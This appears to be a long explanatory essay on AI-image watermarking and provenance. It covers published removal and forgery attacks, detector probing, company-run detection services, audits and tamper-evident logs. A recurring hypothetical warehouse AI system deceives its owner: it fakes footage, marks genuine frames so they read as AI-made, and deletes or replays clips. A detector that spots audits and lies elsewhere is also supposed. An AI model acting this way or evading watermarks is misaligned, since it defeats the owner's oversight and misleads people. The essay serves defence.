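New laws should reduce the number of unmarked generators available. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make synthetic output detectable as far as technically feasible, with fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Young and colleagues explain that, from January 2027, California will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that lack durable disclosures. These rules have little effect on models that people downloaded years ago and run on private servers.

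### Four ways of removing a mark

Someone who receives a picture from a marked generator and wants to hide its origin has to remove the mark. This describes an AI agent that buys pictures from an outside service as well as a human forger. Published attacks fall roughly into four classes:

- Distortion means ordinary editing, such as compression, blurring or added noise.
- Regeneration passes the picture through another model, which reduces it to a compact description and rebuilds it. The rebuilt picture looks much the same, but the faint signal tends to get lost.
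- Spectral attacks alter how quickly brightness varies across the picture, where many schemes place their signal.
- Re-watermarking adds a second mark that interferes with the first.

Researchers had shown before 2026 that a determined attacker could often remove a watermark. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in "Erasing the Invisible", a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, among methods that remove marks almost completely with minimal loss of quality. In 2025 a University of Waterloo team published UnMarker, an attack that requires neither knowledge of the watermark nor access to its detector. It targets spectral patterns because, the team reasoned, a mark that is both invisible and robust has to sit there. According to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, UnMarker worked more than half of the time, including on SynthID. That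 is a serious failure rate for a watermark, but it hardly supports the headline's claim that watermarks offer no defense.

*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks with a new one of the same name on nine academic watermarks, using 100 pictures for each. The new attack is a form of regeneration that adjusts the compact description of a picture until the description no longer correlates with the noise from which the picture appears to have started. Eight of the nine watermarks carry a message, and for these the researchers measured the percentage of bits that were still correct, which would be 50% by guessing.

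| Attack | Class | Message bits still correct, on average | SynthID marks removed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | – |
| Noise, blur, compression, contrast or brightness | Distortion | 90.5% to 94.6% | – |
| Rebuilding with a simple autoencoder | Regeneration | 80.2% | 0 |
| Rebuilding with a diffusion model | Regeneration | 78.8% | 20 |
| UnMarker | Spectral | 91.8% | 20 |
| MarkNull | Regeneration | 53.1% | 20 |

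UnMarker did little damage to most of the newer schemes, so it is not the universal attack it was claimed to be. Removing a watermark also takes less time now. UnMarker needed more than 700 seconds per picture, while a faster version of MarkNull needed half a second.

MarkNull's average of 53.1% correct bits combines results above and below 50%, so it can hide incomplete removal for individual schemes. For the VINE scheme, 64.9% of the bits were still correct after the attack. Matching 65 bits of a 100-bit mark is three standard deviations above chance, so a detector with a low threshold might still report it. The ninth scheme, Tree-Ring, carries no message, and its detector still found the mark in 43% of pictures after the attack.

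The SynthID results fit Google DeepMind's description, because the company says it specifically tested its mark against weak regeneration models such as autoencoders. But the sample was only 20 pictures, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of 86%.

Cao and colleagues also had to ask the Gemini chatbot whether each mark was still there. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when users uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the later ones. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. All nine attacks in the SynthID test scored exactly 0% or 100%. The fault would produce such scores if each attack's pictures had shared a chat, but so could attacks that really did always succeed or always fail. The test therefore needs repeating with more pictures and a direct connection to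 the detector.

Adding a second watermark to remove the first takes less skill. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) observes that adding and removing a mark are nearly the same task, since both aim to change a detector's output without visibly changing the image. The study tested six watermarking schemes as attacks on eight schemes across two image datasets, for 96 combinations. For marks added after generation, applying the same scheme again usually did the most damage. This completely overwrote Pixel Seal, the mark that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* uses to detect misleading manifests.

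Two schemes, ZoDiac and RoSteALS, were more resistant, and no second mark pushed their detection rate below 50%. The paper's claim that re-watermarking "reliably suppresses" the original signal is therefore too broad. An outsider would also struggle to apply a second SynthID mark directly, because Google shares that encoder only with its partners. But unlike the other attacks, re-watermarking leaves a new, readable message in the picture, so the last party to mark it can claim to be its source.

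Other removal methods trade image quality against the number of watermarks removed. *Hide&Seek* (2026) covers parts of a picture and has a model fill them in. One of its two versions removes more watermarks than the other but preserves the picture less well.

Removing a watermark doesn't remove every sign that AI made a picture. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that Gemini still classified all of its own test pictures as AI-generated after researchers had neutralised SynthID and cropped out the visible logo. The researchers suspect that their removal method may have strengthened the remaining traces. Such traces are weaker evidence than a watermark because they may suggest that some model made a picture but carry no message identifying which one.

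In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and to be able to remove its watermark or insert it into other works. Google says this is not true. In *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge, Weatherbed answers the title's question with "Kind of, but not really". The insertion claim matters more than the removal claim, because other researchers had already reported removing the watermark by other means.

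### The impossibility theorem

Each of these attacks might prompt a better watermark, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. The theorem holds even if the detector and its key are secret. It does not cover weak watermarks, which withstand only a specified set of changes, such as light compression.

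The first assumption is that the attacker has a "quality oracle", a way to judge whether an output is as good a response to the prompt as the original. The second is that the attacker also has a "perturbation oracle", a way to make small random changes to an output. Each change must have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and repeated changes must be able to turn the original into all kinds of good outputs within a practical number of steps, a property mathematicians call good mixing.

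The attack is a random walk. The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if quality has not dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the walk's position depends hardly at all on where it started. Let ε be the detector's false-alarm rate, meaning the chance that it flags an output produced without the secret key. Let δ measure how much the walk still depends on its starting point. Since the attacker's changes do not depend on the key either,

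P(final output still has the mark) ≤ ε + δ.

The attacker makes δ small by walking further. The designer cannot respond by raising ε, because the detector would then flag ordinary human work.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks in the output of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. For texts on which the attack had succeeded, a stronger model, GPT-4, compared the versions before and after. It rated the altered texts between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, a slight preference for the originals.

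The proof is sound, so objections have to concern its assumptions or their relevance. One objection is that, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, the attack preserves quality but not meaning. A student can hand in any essay that earns the same grade, but a forger who needs a picture of aisle 7 with the right crates and floor scratches can accept far fewer alternatives. If the definition of quality includes these details, the theorem applies again, but only if small changes still connect the acceptable pictures. They may instead fall into separate groups that the walk cannot move between.

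Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also requires the generator to have many good outputs to choose from. If a prompt permits only one answer, no watermark is possible. This reply is strong when there are many good outputs or only one, but it doesn't settle how well the walk mixes in the cases between, which nobody has proved for realistic pictures.

The quality oracle is the easier assumption to accept. A model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one, and Zhang and colleagues expect the assumption to become safer as models improve. Models in late 2026 judge answers far better than those used in the experiment.

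A more practical objection is that an attack can be possible but still expensive. SynthID's designers concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein, quoted in TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, regards watermarking as harm reduction: "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." This is a good defence of marks on pictures that millions of people share casually, but it is much less reassuring to the warehouse owner, whose AI system can repeat a tedious procedure thousands of times overnight.

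### Forged marks

The bound of e^(−32) applies only to accidental matches and gives no protection against someone who finds a way to make 192 of the 256 bits match.

*Reject and Report* (2026) gives two reasons to forge a watermark. A forger can blame a company for a harmful picture that its model never made, or can discredit an authentic photograph by making it appear AI-generated. People who have forged nothing can also exploit the second possibility by dismissing a true but embarrassing picture as fake.

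Schemes that reuse one pattern are the easiest to forge. The textbook watermark adds a secret pattern of +1 and −1 to the brightness of every pixel. Averaging 10,000 different pictures with this mark reduces the random variation at each pixel from 50 brightness steps to 0.5, which reveals the pattern. *Reject and Report* notes that Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading leak their patterns in this way.

Some attacks require only one marked picture. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested a known method that alters an ordinary picture until it seems to share its starting noise with the marked one. The Tree-Ring detector accepted 92% to 97% of these forgeries, and the Gaussian Shading detector accepted all of them. The paper's own new scheme accepted fewer than 1%. In the two successful attacks, the attacker had the advantage of using the same image model as the generator.

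A related method, reprompting, produces a new picture that carries the same mark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, explains that this can work because the mark is tied to the starting noise, not to what the picture shows. *Reject and Report* found that the detector accepted up to 46% of such forgeries even when the watermark was designed to be statistically undetectable to outsiders.

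SynthID's designers try to prevent copying by making each mark depend on the picture that carries it, so a mark copied from one picture should fail on another. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents an attack intended to work on these content-dependent marks too. Its model learns from computer-made examples to recognize artificial disturbances in pictures, then isolates the mark in a single picture to remove or transfer it. The model needs no real watermarked pictures for training and no access to the detector.

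Text watermarks can also be forged and removed. *MarkSec* (2026) describes attackers who use statistics to work out which words a watermark favours, then forge the mark by steering their own text towards those words. They can also remove the mark by avoiding them.

Google DeepMind suggests that, as a second check against forgery, it could keep fingerprints of the pictures its models generate and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches one of them. A forged watermark on a real photograph would normally fail this check, but the company would have to store a fingerprint for every generated picture, and false matches would increase as the database grew.

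*Reject and Report* proposes that detectors also report failed forgeries. At present a rejected forgery looks like any other unmarked picture, so the watermark's owner never learns of the attack and has no reason to change keys or warn anyone. Reporting helps only if the forger is not the owner, because an AI system that runs the encoder can put a technically genuine mark on any picture.

### Real photographs that read as synthetic

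An attacker can put a watermark on a real photograph without breaking the watermarking scheme. In a scenario from Young and colleagues, the attacker uploads an authentic picture to a generative editing tool and asks for a trivial change, such as erasing an insignificant detail. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest that correctly states that AI modified part of the picture. A site that reads only the watermark then labels the picture as AI-generated or AI-modified. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack because it uses an accurate signal to create a false impression.

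Google told the fact-checking charity Full Fact that a SynthID watermark cannot show whether AI created a whole picture or only modified an existing one (*A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*). TechCabal notes that Google's dedicated detector can highlight the regions that seem to carry a watermark, which helps if the watermark covers only the edited part.

A detector can also flag a real photograph for AI use when no attacker is involved. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation. In such disputes, the detector may be wrong, or an app may have used AI without the photographer's knowledge. Young and colleagues mention that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically.

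Such edits can matter far more than chance errors. In the earlier example, 54% of false pictures had a detectable mark. If one real photograph in a thousand also has one because somebody edited it with AI, a mark is 540 times as likely on a false picture as on a real one. If one real photograph in ten has a mark, the ratio falls to 5.4. The coin-toss false-alarm rate of 1 in 10^14 is too small to affect either ratio.

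The warehouse system could exploit this more thoroughly than an outsider. Suppose it has genuine footage of empty shelves that it cannot delete without raising suspicion. It could send each frame to a commercial editor that watermarks its output, asking only for a speck of dust to be removed, and then use an unmarked model to generate pictures of full shelves. A detector would correctly find the watermark only in the genuine footage, so anyone who treated the watermark as a sign of fakery would reject that footage and accept the generated pictures.

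The reverse, passing off a generated picture as a photograph, takes more work. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the manifest and watermark from a generated picture, adds an assertion that a camera took it, and signs it with a stolen certificate. A validator can reject the signature once somebody has reported the theft, but there is no theft to report if an AI system has legitimate access to the signing key.

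Young and colleagues want verification sites to display thumbnails and edit locations. These would help against the trivial edit, because a viewer could see that AI removed a speck of dust and left the shelves alone. This works only if the manifest is still available and the tool recorded the edit accurately. If a social media platform has removed the manifest and no copy can be found, only the watermark remains, and the viewer gets the same result whether AI removed a speck of dust or fabricated the warehouse.

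## Watermark detectors run by the company that runs the generator

The warehouse owner cannot check the picture for a SynthID mark herself, because Google keeps the detector secret. She has to send the picture to a service and rely on the answer. The company that runs the service usually also runs the generator whose marks it detects. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query such a service about content its operator may prefer not to acknowledge, and then use the answers as evidence.

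### The services in late 2026

Google opened its dedicated website, SynthID Detector, to everyone on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of offering it only to selected testers such as journalists. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, but that users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. TechCentral.ie's *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* reports that Google's other checks, in Gemini, Search and Chrome, together handle over a million requests a day.

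OpenAI has run a public page called Verify since May 2026 and now also offers an API that lets other software send files for checking.

| Service | Who may use it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Signed-in users, about ten pictures a day | Google's SynthID marks, content credentials |
| Google Search and Chrome | Users of the search tools and browser | Google's SynthID marks |
| SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | SynthID marks from Google and its partners |
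| Google Cloud detection API | Selected partners, such as Shutterstock and Snap | Output of Google's and "other popular" models |
| OpenAI Verify | Anyone | OpenAI's SynthID marks and content credentials |
| OpenAI Content Provenance API | Developers, within strict limits | The same |
| OpenAI text detector | Approved research institutions | OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain |

Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* notes that Meta's separate tool recognises pictures from Meta's latest image models but not from the company's earlier ones.

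Checking one frame a minute from a single warehouse camera means checking 1,440 pictures a day, far above Gemini's quota. OpenAI grants higher limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but currently excludes commercial fraud prevention, the owner's intended use.

### What "detected" and "not detected" mean

When a file tests positive on Google's site, Google tells the user that it "was made or edited with Google AI" and may have been edited further since, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*. OpenAI has become more cautious. In May, it told users that a signal meant "the image was generated by OpenAI tools", as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026). By November, it said on its help page only that an OpenAI tool had likely processed the file, and that the signal does not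 show how much of the content the tool made. The later wording is better because a trivial edit can leave the same mark.

The two companies explain a negative result differently. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini, says that if the check finds no mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, because the same page says a mark can become undetectable after many alterations. The page also describes a third, inconclusive result for very simple pictures and very small edits.

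OpenAI's API documentation, *Content provenance*, warns that a "not detected" result does not prove that a person made the content or that OpenAI's tools did not make it. The image may come from an older model or another company, or its watermark may have degraded.

Failure to detect a watermark in text is weak evidence that the text is unmarked, even when nobody has edited it. OpenAI tested textGrain in the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. Before engineers strengthened the signal, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of marked Spanish texts but only 42.2% of marked Romanian ones. At that strength, a "not detected" result is about 1.7 times as likely for an unmarked Romanian text as for a marked one (99% against 57.8%).

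OpenAI's API reports content credentials as "detected" if the manifest names OpenAI as its issuer, records AI generation, and is either "trusted" or only "valid". A manifest can be valid without a certificate from a listed authority, so a forger could write "OpenAI" into a home-made certificate and get a positive result, unless OpenAI checks the issuer in some other way. The API also returns the validation state, so developers can choose to accept only "trusted" manifests.

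### When a chat model passes on the result

Google lets people upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. Google therefore supplies the generator, the detector and the chat model that reports the result. The chat model has to call the detector, send it the right file and report the result correctly. Users have seen mistakes that could come from any of these steps.

On 22 January 2026, journalists asked Gemini about a picture the White House had posted, which appeared to show the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Gemini gave three answers, according to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026). It first cited SynthID and said that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture. Hours later, it called the picture an authentic photograph and didn't mention SynthID, although the journalists had specifically asked for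 a SynthID check. Less than an hour after that, it cited SynthID again and said that Google's AI had not made the picture.

The second answer was wrong, because the White House did not dispute that it had doctored the picture. Nobody outside Google could easily tell which of the other two was right. Google could not reproduce the first answer and never explained the discrepancy. The journalists had screenshots of the answers but had not kept the exact wording of their question.

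In July, Lead Stories found that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat when asked about later files. This fault involved a different step. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a notice after each question indicating that Gemini was contacting the detection tool, and Schenk suspects that Gemini mixed up the results afterwards. This fault probably does not explain the White House case, because Gemini's first answer there distinguished between files in the same chat.

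Chat models also answer questions about whether an image is real without using a detector. In November 2025, before Google added SynthID checks to Search, its AI Mode told people that a picture of a fugitive Philippine politician was authentic. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP traced the picture's creator and established that Google's own AI had generated it, as RNZ (2025) reported. Full Fact began routinely asking major chatbots about claims in February 2026 and counted 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real.

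A dedicated detection page removes the chat model from the process, so the owner should use one when she can. She should also upload the file herself, because an AI system uploading it for her could send a different picture.

### Why detectors stay closed

Anyone with unlimited access to a detector can use it to learn the mark. The textbook watermark is a secret pattern of +1 and −1 over a million pixels. If a service returned the exact score, an attacker could brighten one pixel by one step and see whether the score rose or fell by a millionth. A rise means the pattern has +1 at that pixel, and a fall means −1. A million queries would reveal the whole pattern, which the attacker could then subtract from marked pictures or add to real ones.

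Replacing the detector's score with a yes or no makes it harder for an attacker to work out the watermark pattern, but does not prevent it. The attacker fades a marked picture towards plain grey until the detector only just stops finding the watermark, then brightens a single pixel strongly. If the detector finds the watermark again, the pattern has +1 at that pixel. Detectors built from neural networks have no such fixed pattern, but similar probing shows which changes push a picture towards either answer.

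OpenAI forbids repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark, which Young and colleagues call an "oracle attack". OpenAI says its strict rate limits protect against misuse. A million queries take less than three hours at 100 a second, but 274 years at Gemini's limit of ten pictures a day. Young and colleagues want further safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before companies open their detectors to the public.

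How much access helps in practice depends on what the detector returns. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, a study from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured this for text watermarks. The attackers either had another language model rephrase the text or replaced about 10% of its words. These are the success rates against a common scheme with one key:

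| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by word changes | Forgery by word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every word or word piece | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

Detectors that return detailed scores are dangerous, especially because the scores make watermarks easy to forge. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little extra help, since rephrasing the text already removes most watermarks without any access to the detector. This weakens the usual argument for keeping detectors secret, but so far only for text. In the yes-or-no tests, attackers mainly used the answer to decide when to stop. Yes-or-no answers may help attackers more with pictures, which allow millions of tiny adjustments that no viewer would notice.

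### The case for company-run detectors

A company has a motive to answer "not detected" falsely to avoid blame for a harmful picture, and "detected" falsely to discredit a genuine photograph that embarrasses it. If one supplier provides the warehouse system, the image generator and the detector, the owner is asking that supplier whether its own product has deceived her. The errors in Gemini's answers look like software faults rather than lies, but she could not tell the difference from the answer alone.

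The companies have good reasons to run detectors themselves. They can limit the key to a few people, change the encoder and detector together when an attack becomes known, and offer free checks where people already look at pictures. By May 2026, people had used Gemini's check 50 million times, according to FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). An independent laboratory would need the companies' cooperation and somebody to pay for the computers.

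OpenAI's pictures have both credentials and a watermark, which OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes as reinforcing each other. Anyone with an ordinary validator can check OpenAI's signature in the credentials, so a false "not detected" about a picture with its credentials intact would be easy to expose. Once a platform has stripped the credentials, only the watermark remains, and outsiders depend on the detector again.

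For the great majority of pictures, the company has no stake in the detector's result, and the arrangement works well enough. Problems arise with the rare pictures where it does have a stake, and an outside audit would have to find exactly those pictures.

### How much an audit can establish

Suppose an auditor generates n pictures with the company's model and submits the untouched originals to its detector, which should find a mark in all of them. If the detector gives a false answer at random with probability p, the chance that it passes every test is

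(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a detector's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without an error, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 1% after 300 error-free tests and 0.1% after 3,000.

An auditor needs about three million tests to have a 95% chance of catching a detector rigged to misreport one file in a million. At ten checks a day, one Gemini account would take 821 years to run them. At Google's volume of a million requests a day, such a detector would still misreport about one file every day.

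The attacker in the textbook example needed a million queries, so a quota low enough to stop that attack also stops an auditor. OpenAI can raise the limit for an organisation that applies, but then the company under audit approves its own auditor and knows which account to treat specially. Limiting near-identical files instead of total queries might work better, because an attacker has to submit thousands of slight variations on one picture, while an auditor can use a different picture each time.

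Honest mistakes make small numbers of lies harder to find. If the detector misses one original in a thousand by accident, three million tests produce about 3,000 accidental misses and three lies. Chance typically moves the total up or down by about 55, so the auditor could not detect the lies from the total alone and would have to investigate the misses one by one.

An auditor who knows why the company might lie can avoid most of this work. If the company lies about 1% of the pictures that could get it into legal trouble, 300 tests with such pictures are enough, provided the auditor can make or obtain them.

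All of this assumes that the detector treats tests like any other file. A detector that recognises tests and gives correct results on them will pass any number of them, even if it gives false results on other files. Volkswagen's engine software did much the same with emissions tests, running cleanly in the laboratory but not on the road. A detector could recognise an auditor's account, a burst of uploads or the typical look of test pictures. The company's own generator also made the test pictures. If the company stores each picture's fingerprint with the account that ordered it, as it could to guard against forged marks, it can look up which pictures belong to the auditor.

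### Ways to check without relying on the operator

Several techniques could reduce this dependence, but they prove different things.

| Technique | What it proves | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent operators | That separate detectors agree | Each copy of the detector may leak | Partly in use |
| Publicly verifiable watermark | That the mark fits a public key | Long texts or a fragile mark | Research |
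| Zero-knowledge proof | That the answer follows from a fixed key and rule | Computation, and the operator's cooperation | Working research systems for text |
| Blind audit | An upper limit on errors for files like the tests | Many accounts and queries | Possible now on a small scale |
| Signed and logged answers | What the service answered and when | Little computation, some loss of privacy | Standard cryptography |

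**Independent operators**

Two companies already offer checks for OpenAI's pictures: Verify and Google's SynthID Detector both read OpenAI's marks. If one gave a false answer, the other's answer could conflict with it. All the public services that read the mark in Google's own pictures belong to Google. Two operators may not be independent if they run the same software, because one fault in SynthID could make both give false answers. If one service only forwards files to the other, both answers come from the same detector.

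Anyone can check a publicly verifiable watermark with a public key, as with a digital signature. Luan and colleagues explain that these watermarks need long passages, often hundreds of words or word pieces. Milis and colleagues conclude that no publicly verifiable scheme is yet both robust and fast.

They propose a compromise that splits an ordinary text watermark between two keys. The generator picks one of the keys at random for each word, and the company publishes only one key. In an untouched text, the scores under both keys are about equal. An attacker who uses the public detector to forge a mark raises only the public score:

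T = public score − private score.

The company's software checks whether T is suspiciously large by randomly flipping the sign of each word's difference and adding up the results, many times over. It reports tampering if fewer than one in a thousand of these totals are as large as T. The strongest forgery method got past the public detector on almost all texts, but the full test detected most of these cases.

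The compromise only partly helps outsiders, because the company still holds the private key. If a public check links an embarrassing text to its model, the company can reply that its private test shows a forgery, and nobody else can run that test.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** Such a proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly with a secret number, without revealing the number. Luan and colleagues built a text detector called VOW on this principle. It uses a watermark that secretly colours possible next words green or red and makes the model favour green ones. A check has four steps:

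1. Before using the watermark, the company publishes a signed record that fixes its key, without revealing it, and the exact statistical test.
2. The auditor's software pairs each word with the words before it, disguises the pairs mathematically and sends them to the company.
3. The company applies its secret key to the disguised pairs and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key fixed in the record.
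4. The auditor's software checks the proof, removes the disguise, counts the green words and runs the test itself.

The company never sees the text, so it cannot recognise a test by its content. It can refuse to answer, but it cannot give a false result without failing the check. The auditor can keep a record of the exchange and show it to a court, which can repeat the calculation without the company's help. In trials, VOW detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens (words or word pieces) and wrongly flagged six unmarked texts in a million.

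The proof covers the detector but not the generator, so a company that never marked a text can prove that the text has no mark. Someone else can use the detector's feedback to assemble a text that passes as marked, and paraphrasing weakens the mark considerably. VOW also does not work on photographs. SynthID uses a neural network to detect marks in pictures, and proving the network's whole calculation would be much more demanding than proving a count of green words.

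**Blind audits.** An auditor can spread tests over many ordinary accounts and choose files that resemble normal uploads. Newsrooms, for example, could mix pictures of known origin into their daily checks. This makes the tests harder to recognise, but the bound of 3/n still applies, and some services' terms may restrict such testing.

The detector could sign each answer together with a hash of the file and the time, and put a copy in a public log. The file's owner could then prove which answer she received, and two contradictory answers about the same file would be evidence against the service. In the White House case, a signed answer would have shown whether the first result came from the detector or from the chat model, but not whether the result was right. The example responses in OpenAI's documentation include a time but neither a signature nor a hash of the file. Adding both would take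 little work, so this is probably the best place to start.

### Marking and detection laws

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool. The tool must recognise images, video and sound made by the provider's own system, but need not cover text. The provider may limit access to it when there is a demonstrable security risk. Legislators moved the Act's start date from January to 2 August 2026. The Act makes the company that runs the generator responsible for the detector, and does not require an outsider to test its results.

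Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires synthetic output, including text, to be detectable. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until February 2027 for generators already on the market. Luan and colleagues argue that a duty to make content detectable in practice means running a detection service, because a secret-key watermark is useless to anyone without the key.

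A code of practice spells out the EU's marking duties. OpenAI says that it has signed the code, along with several other major providers, and that code snippets and texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, are exempt. OpenAI now marks ChatGPT's text in the EU, but only research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use the text detector. OpenAI regards this restriction as consistent with its obligations. If the warehouse system used ChatGPT to write the owner's morning stock report, the text could carry a watermark that she cannot check for.

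## Stored records: deletion, replacement and false dates

When the warehouse owner doubts a stock report, she can go back to the footage behind it. But the AI system keeps that footage, and it can mislead her without altering a single signed byte:

- It can delete a clip. The remaining clips still validate, because each signature covers only its own file.
- It can keep the clip and strip its credential.
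- It can replay an old signed clip when she asks for a current one.
- It can strip the credential from an old clip and sign the clip again as new, if it has access to a signing key.
- It can show different archives to different people, a trick known as equivocation.

C2PA's implementation guidance describes a case of re-signing. Alice films civil unrest, and a copy of her manifest goes into a repository that news organisations maintain. Years later, Mallory replaces her manifest with a new one and passes the video off as recent. Bob, a news producer, looks up the video by its soft binding, finds Alice's manifest and sees that it is older. Bob's check works because Mallory does not run the repository. The warehouse system runs its own archive, so it could fail to return the older record.

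### What a time-stamp proves

A time-stamping service only needs a file's hash, so the file stays private and the service doesn't need to store anything. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) points out that a dishonest service can still sign any date it likes.

Even an honest time-stamp proves only that a clip existed by a certain date. A clip stamped on Tuesday may be years older. The owner can detect footage made on Thursday but dated Tuesday, because it cannot have an honest time-stamp from Tuesday. The owner can detect old footage replayed as new only if the clip was stamped when it was new and the owner sees that original stamp. An attacker may be able to replace it with a later one.

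Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that to prove a document existed before a given moment, its author must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the publication of its hash. To prove that it was created after a given moment, the author must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. For example, a camera's owner could send it a new random number every morning to sign together with each clip, so a clip signed on Tuesday would not contain Thursday's number. However, a system that can use the camera's key could still sign an old clip with the new number. A system that can put a screen in front of the lens could replay the old clip for the camera to record and sign, without needing access to the key.

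### One missing clip out of 1,440

Haber and Stornetta's solution to the dishonest service imitates a laboratory notebook, in which numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove or insert one. Each new record includes a hash that depends on all the records before it. In simplified form, the chain is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ i ‖ x_i),

where x_i is the hash of clip i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0.

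Suppose a warehouse camera records 1,440 one-minute clips a day. Clip 872, which begins at 14:31, shows a lorry leaving with the owner's crates, and the AI system deletes it.

Sequence numbers may be enough to reveal the gap, because they jump from 871 to 873. This works if the camera signs the number as part of each clip. If the archive assigns the numbers, the system can renumber the clips that remain.

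The hash chain makes renumbering harder to hide. If the system deletes the video but leaves its hash in the chain, the chain still verifies, and the owner can ask for the file that belongs to entry 872. To remove the entry as well, the system has to recompute the values for the 568 clips that follow, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The new chain of 1,439 clips also verifies, but it ends in a different value.

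The owner can detect the change only if she has access to a copy of the original final value, h_1440, that the system cannot rewrite. If the system sent that value to her phone at midnight and deletes the clip the next morning, the new chain's final value will not match the one on her phone. If the value exists only in the system's database, the system replaces it along with everything else. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar chain for the decisions of AI agents, warns that only an external anchor can expose a privileged user who rewrites the whole table. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that keeping an append-only log inside the operator's domain still requires others to trust the operator.

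Newspaper advertisements work well as an anchor. Bayer and colleagues suggested them because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020).

Publishing more often also gives the system less time to leave out a record. If it publishes one value a day, it can delete clip 872 at 18:00 and publish a value at midnight for a chain that never included the clip. Publishing every ten minutes would leave it at most ten minutes to decide whether to delete a clip. Haber and Stornetta observe that time-stamping protects documents best when nobody knows until later which ones will be incriminating. It therefore works better against a system that miscounts crates and only later has a reason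 to hide the footage than against one that planned the theft and knows in advance which minute to leave out.

### Merkle trees

Checking one clip against a published chain value can require recomputing every link between them. A Merkle tree reduces this work by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how public logs of website certificates use such trees, so that website owners can discover certificates that an authority should not have issued.

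Take a log of four clips with hashes a, b, c and d. The tree is

g = H(a ‖ b), h = H(c ‖ d), root = H(g ‖ h).

To prove that the third clip is in the log, the log's keeper supplies d and g. The owner hashes the clip to get c, computes h from c and d, computes the root from g and h, and compares it with the published root. The real standard also puts one byte in front of records and a different one in front of combined hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

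This inclusion proof needs at most log₂ N hashes, rounded up, for a log of N records, so doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. For a million records, or almost two years of clips from one warehouse camera, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A certificate log that Let's Encrypt closed in June 2026 has 926,067,188 entries, and a proof for any of them needs about 30 hashes.

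A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with the whole of an older one. If three more clips are added to the four in the example, the keeper supplies one hash, m, that covers the new clips. The owner checks that H(old root ‖ m) equals the new root. If the system removes a clip after she has stored a root, it can no longer produce a valid proof.

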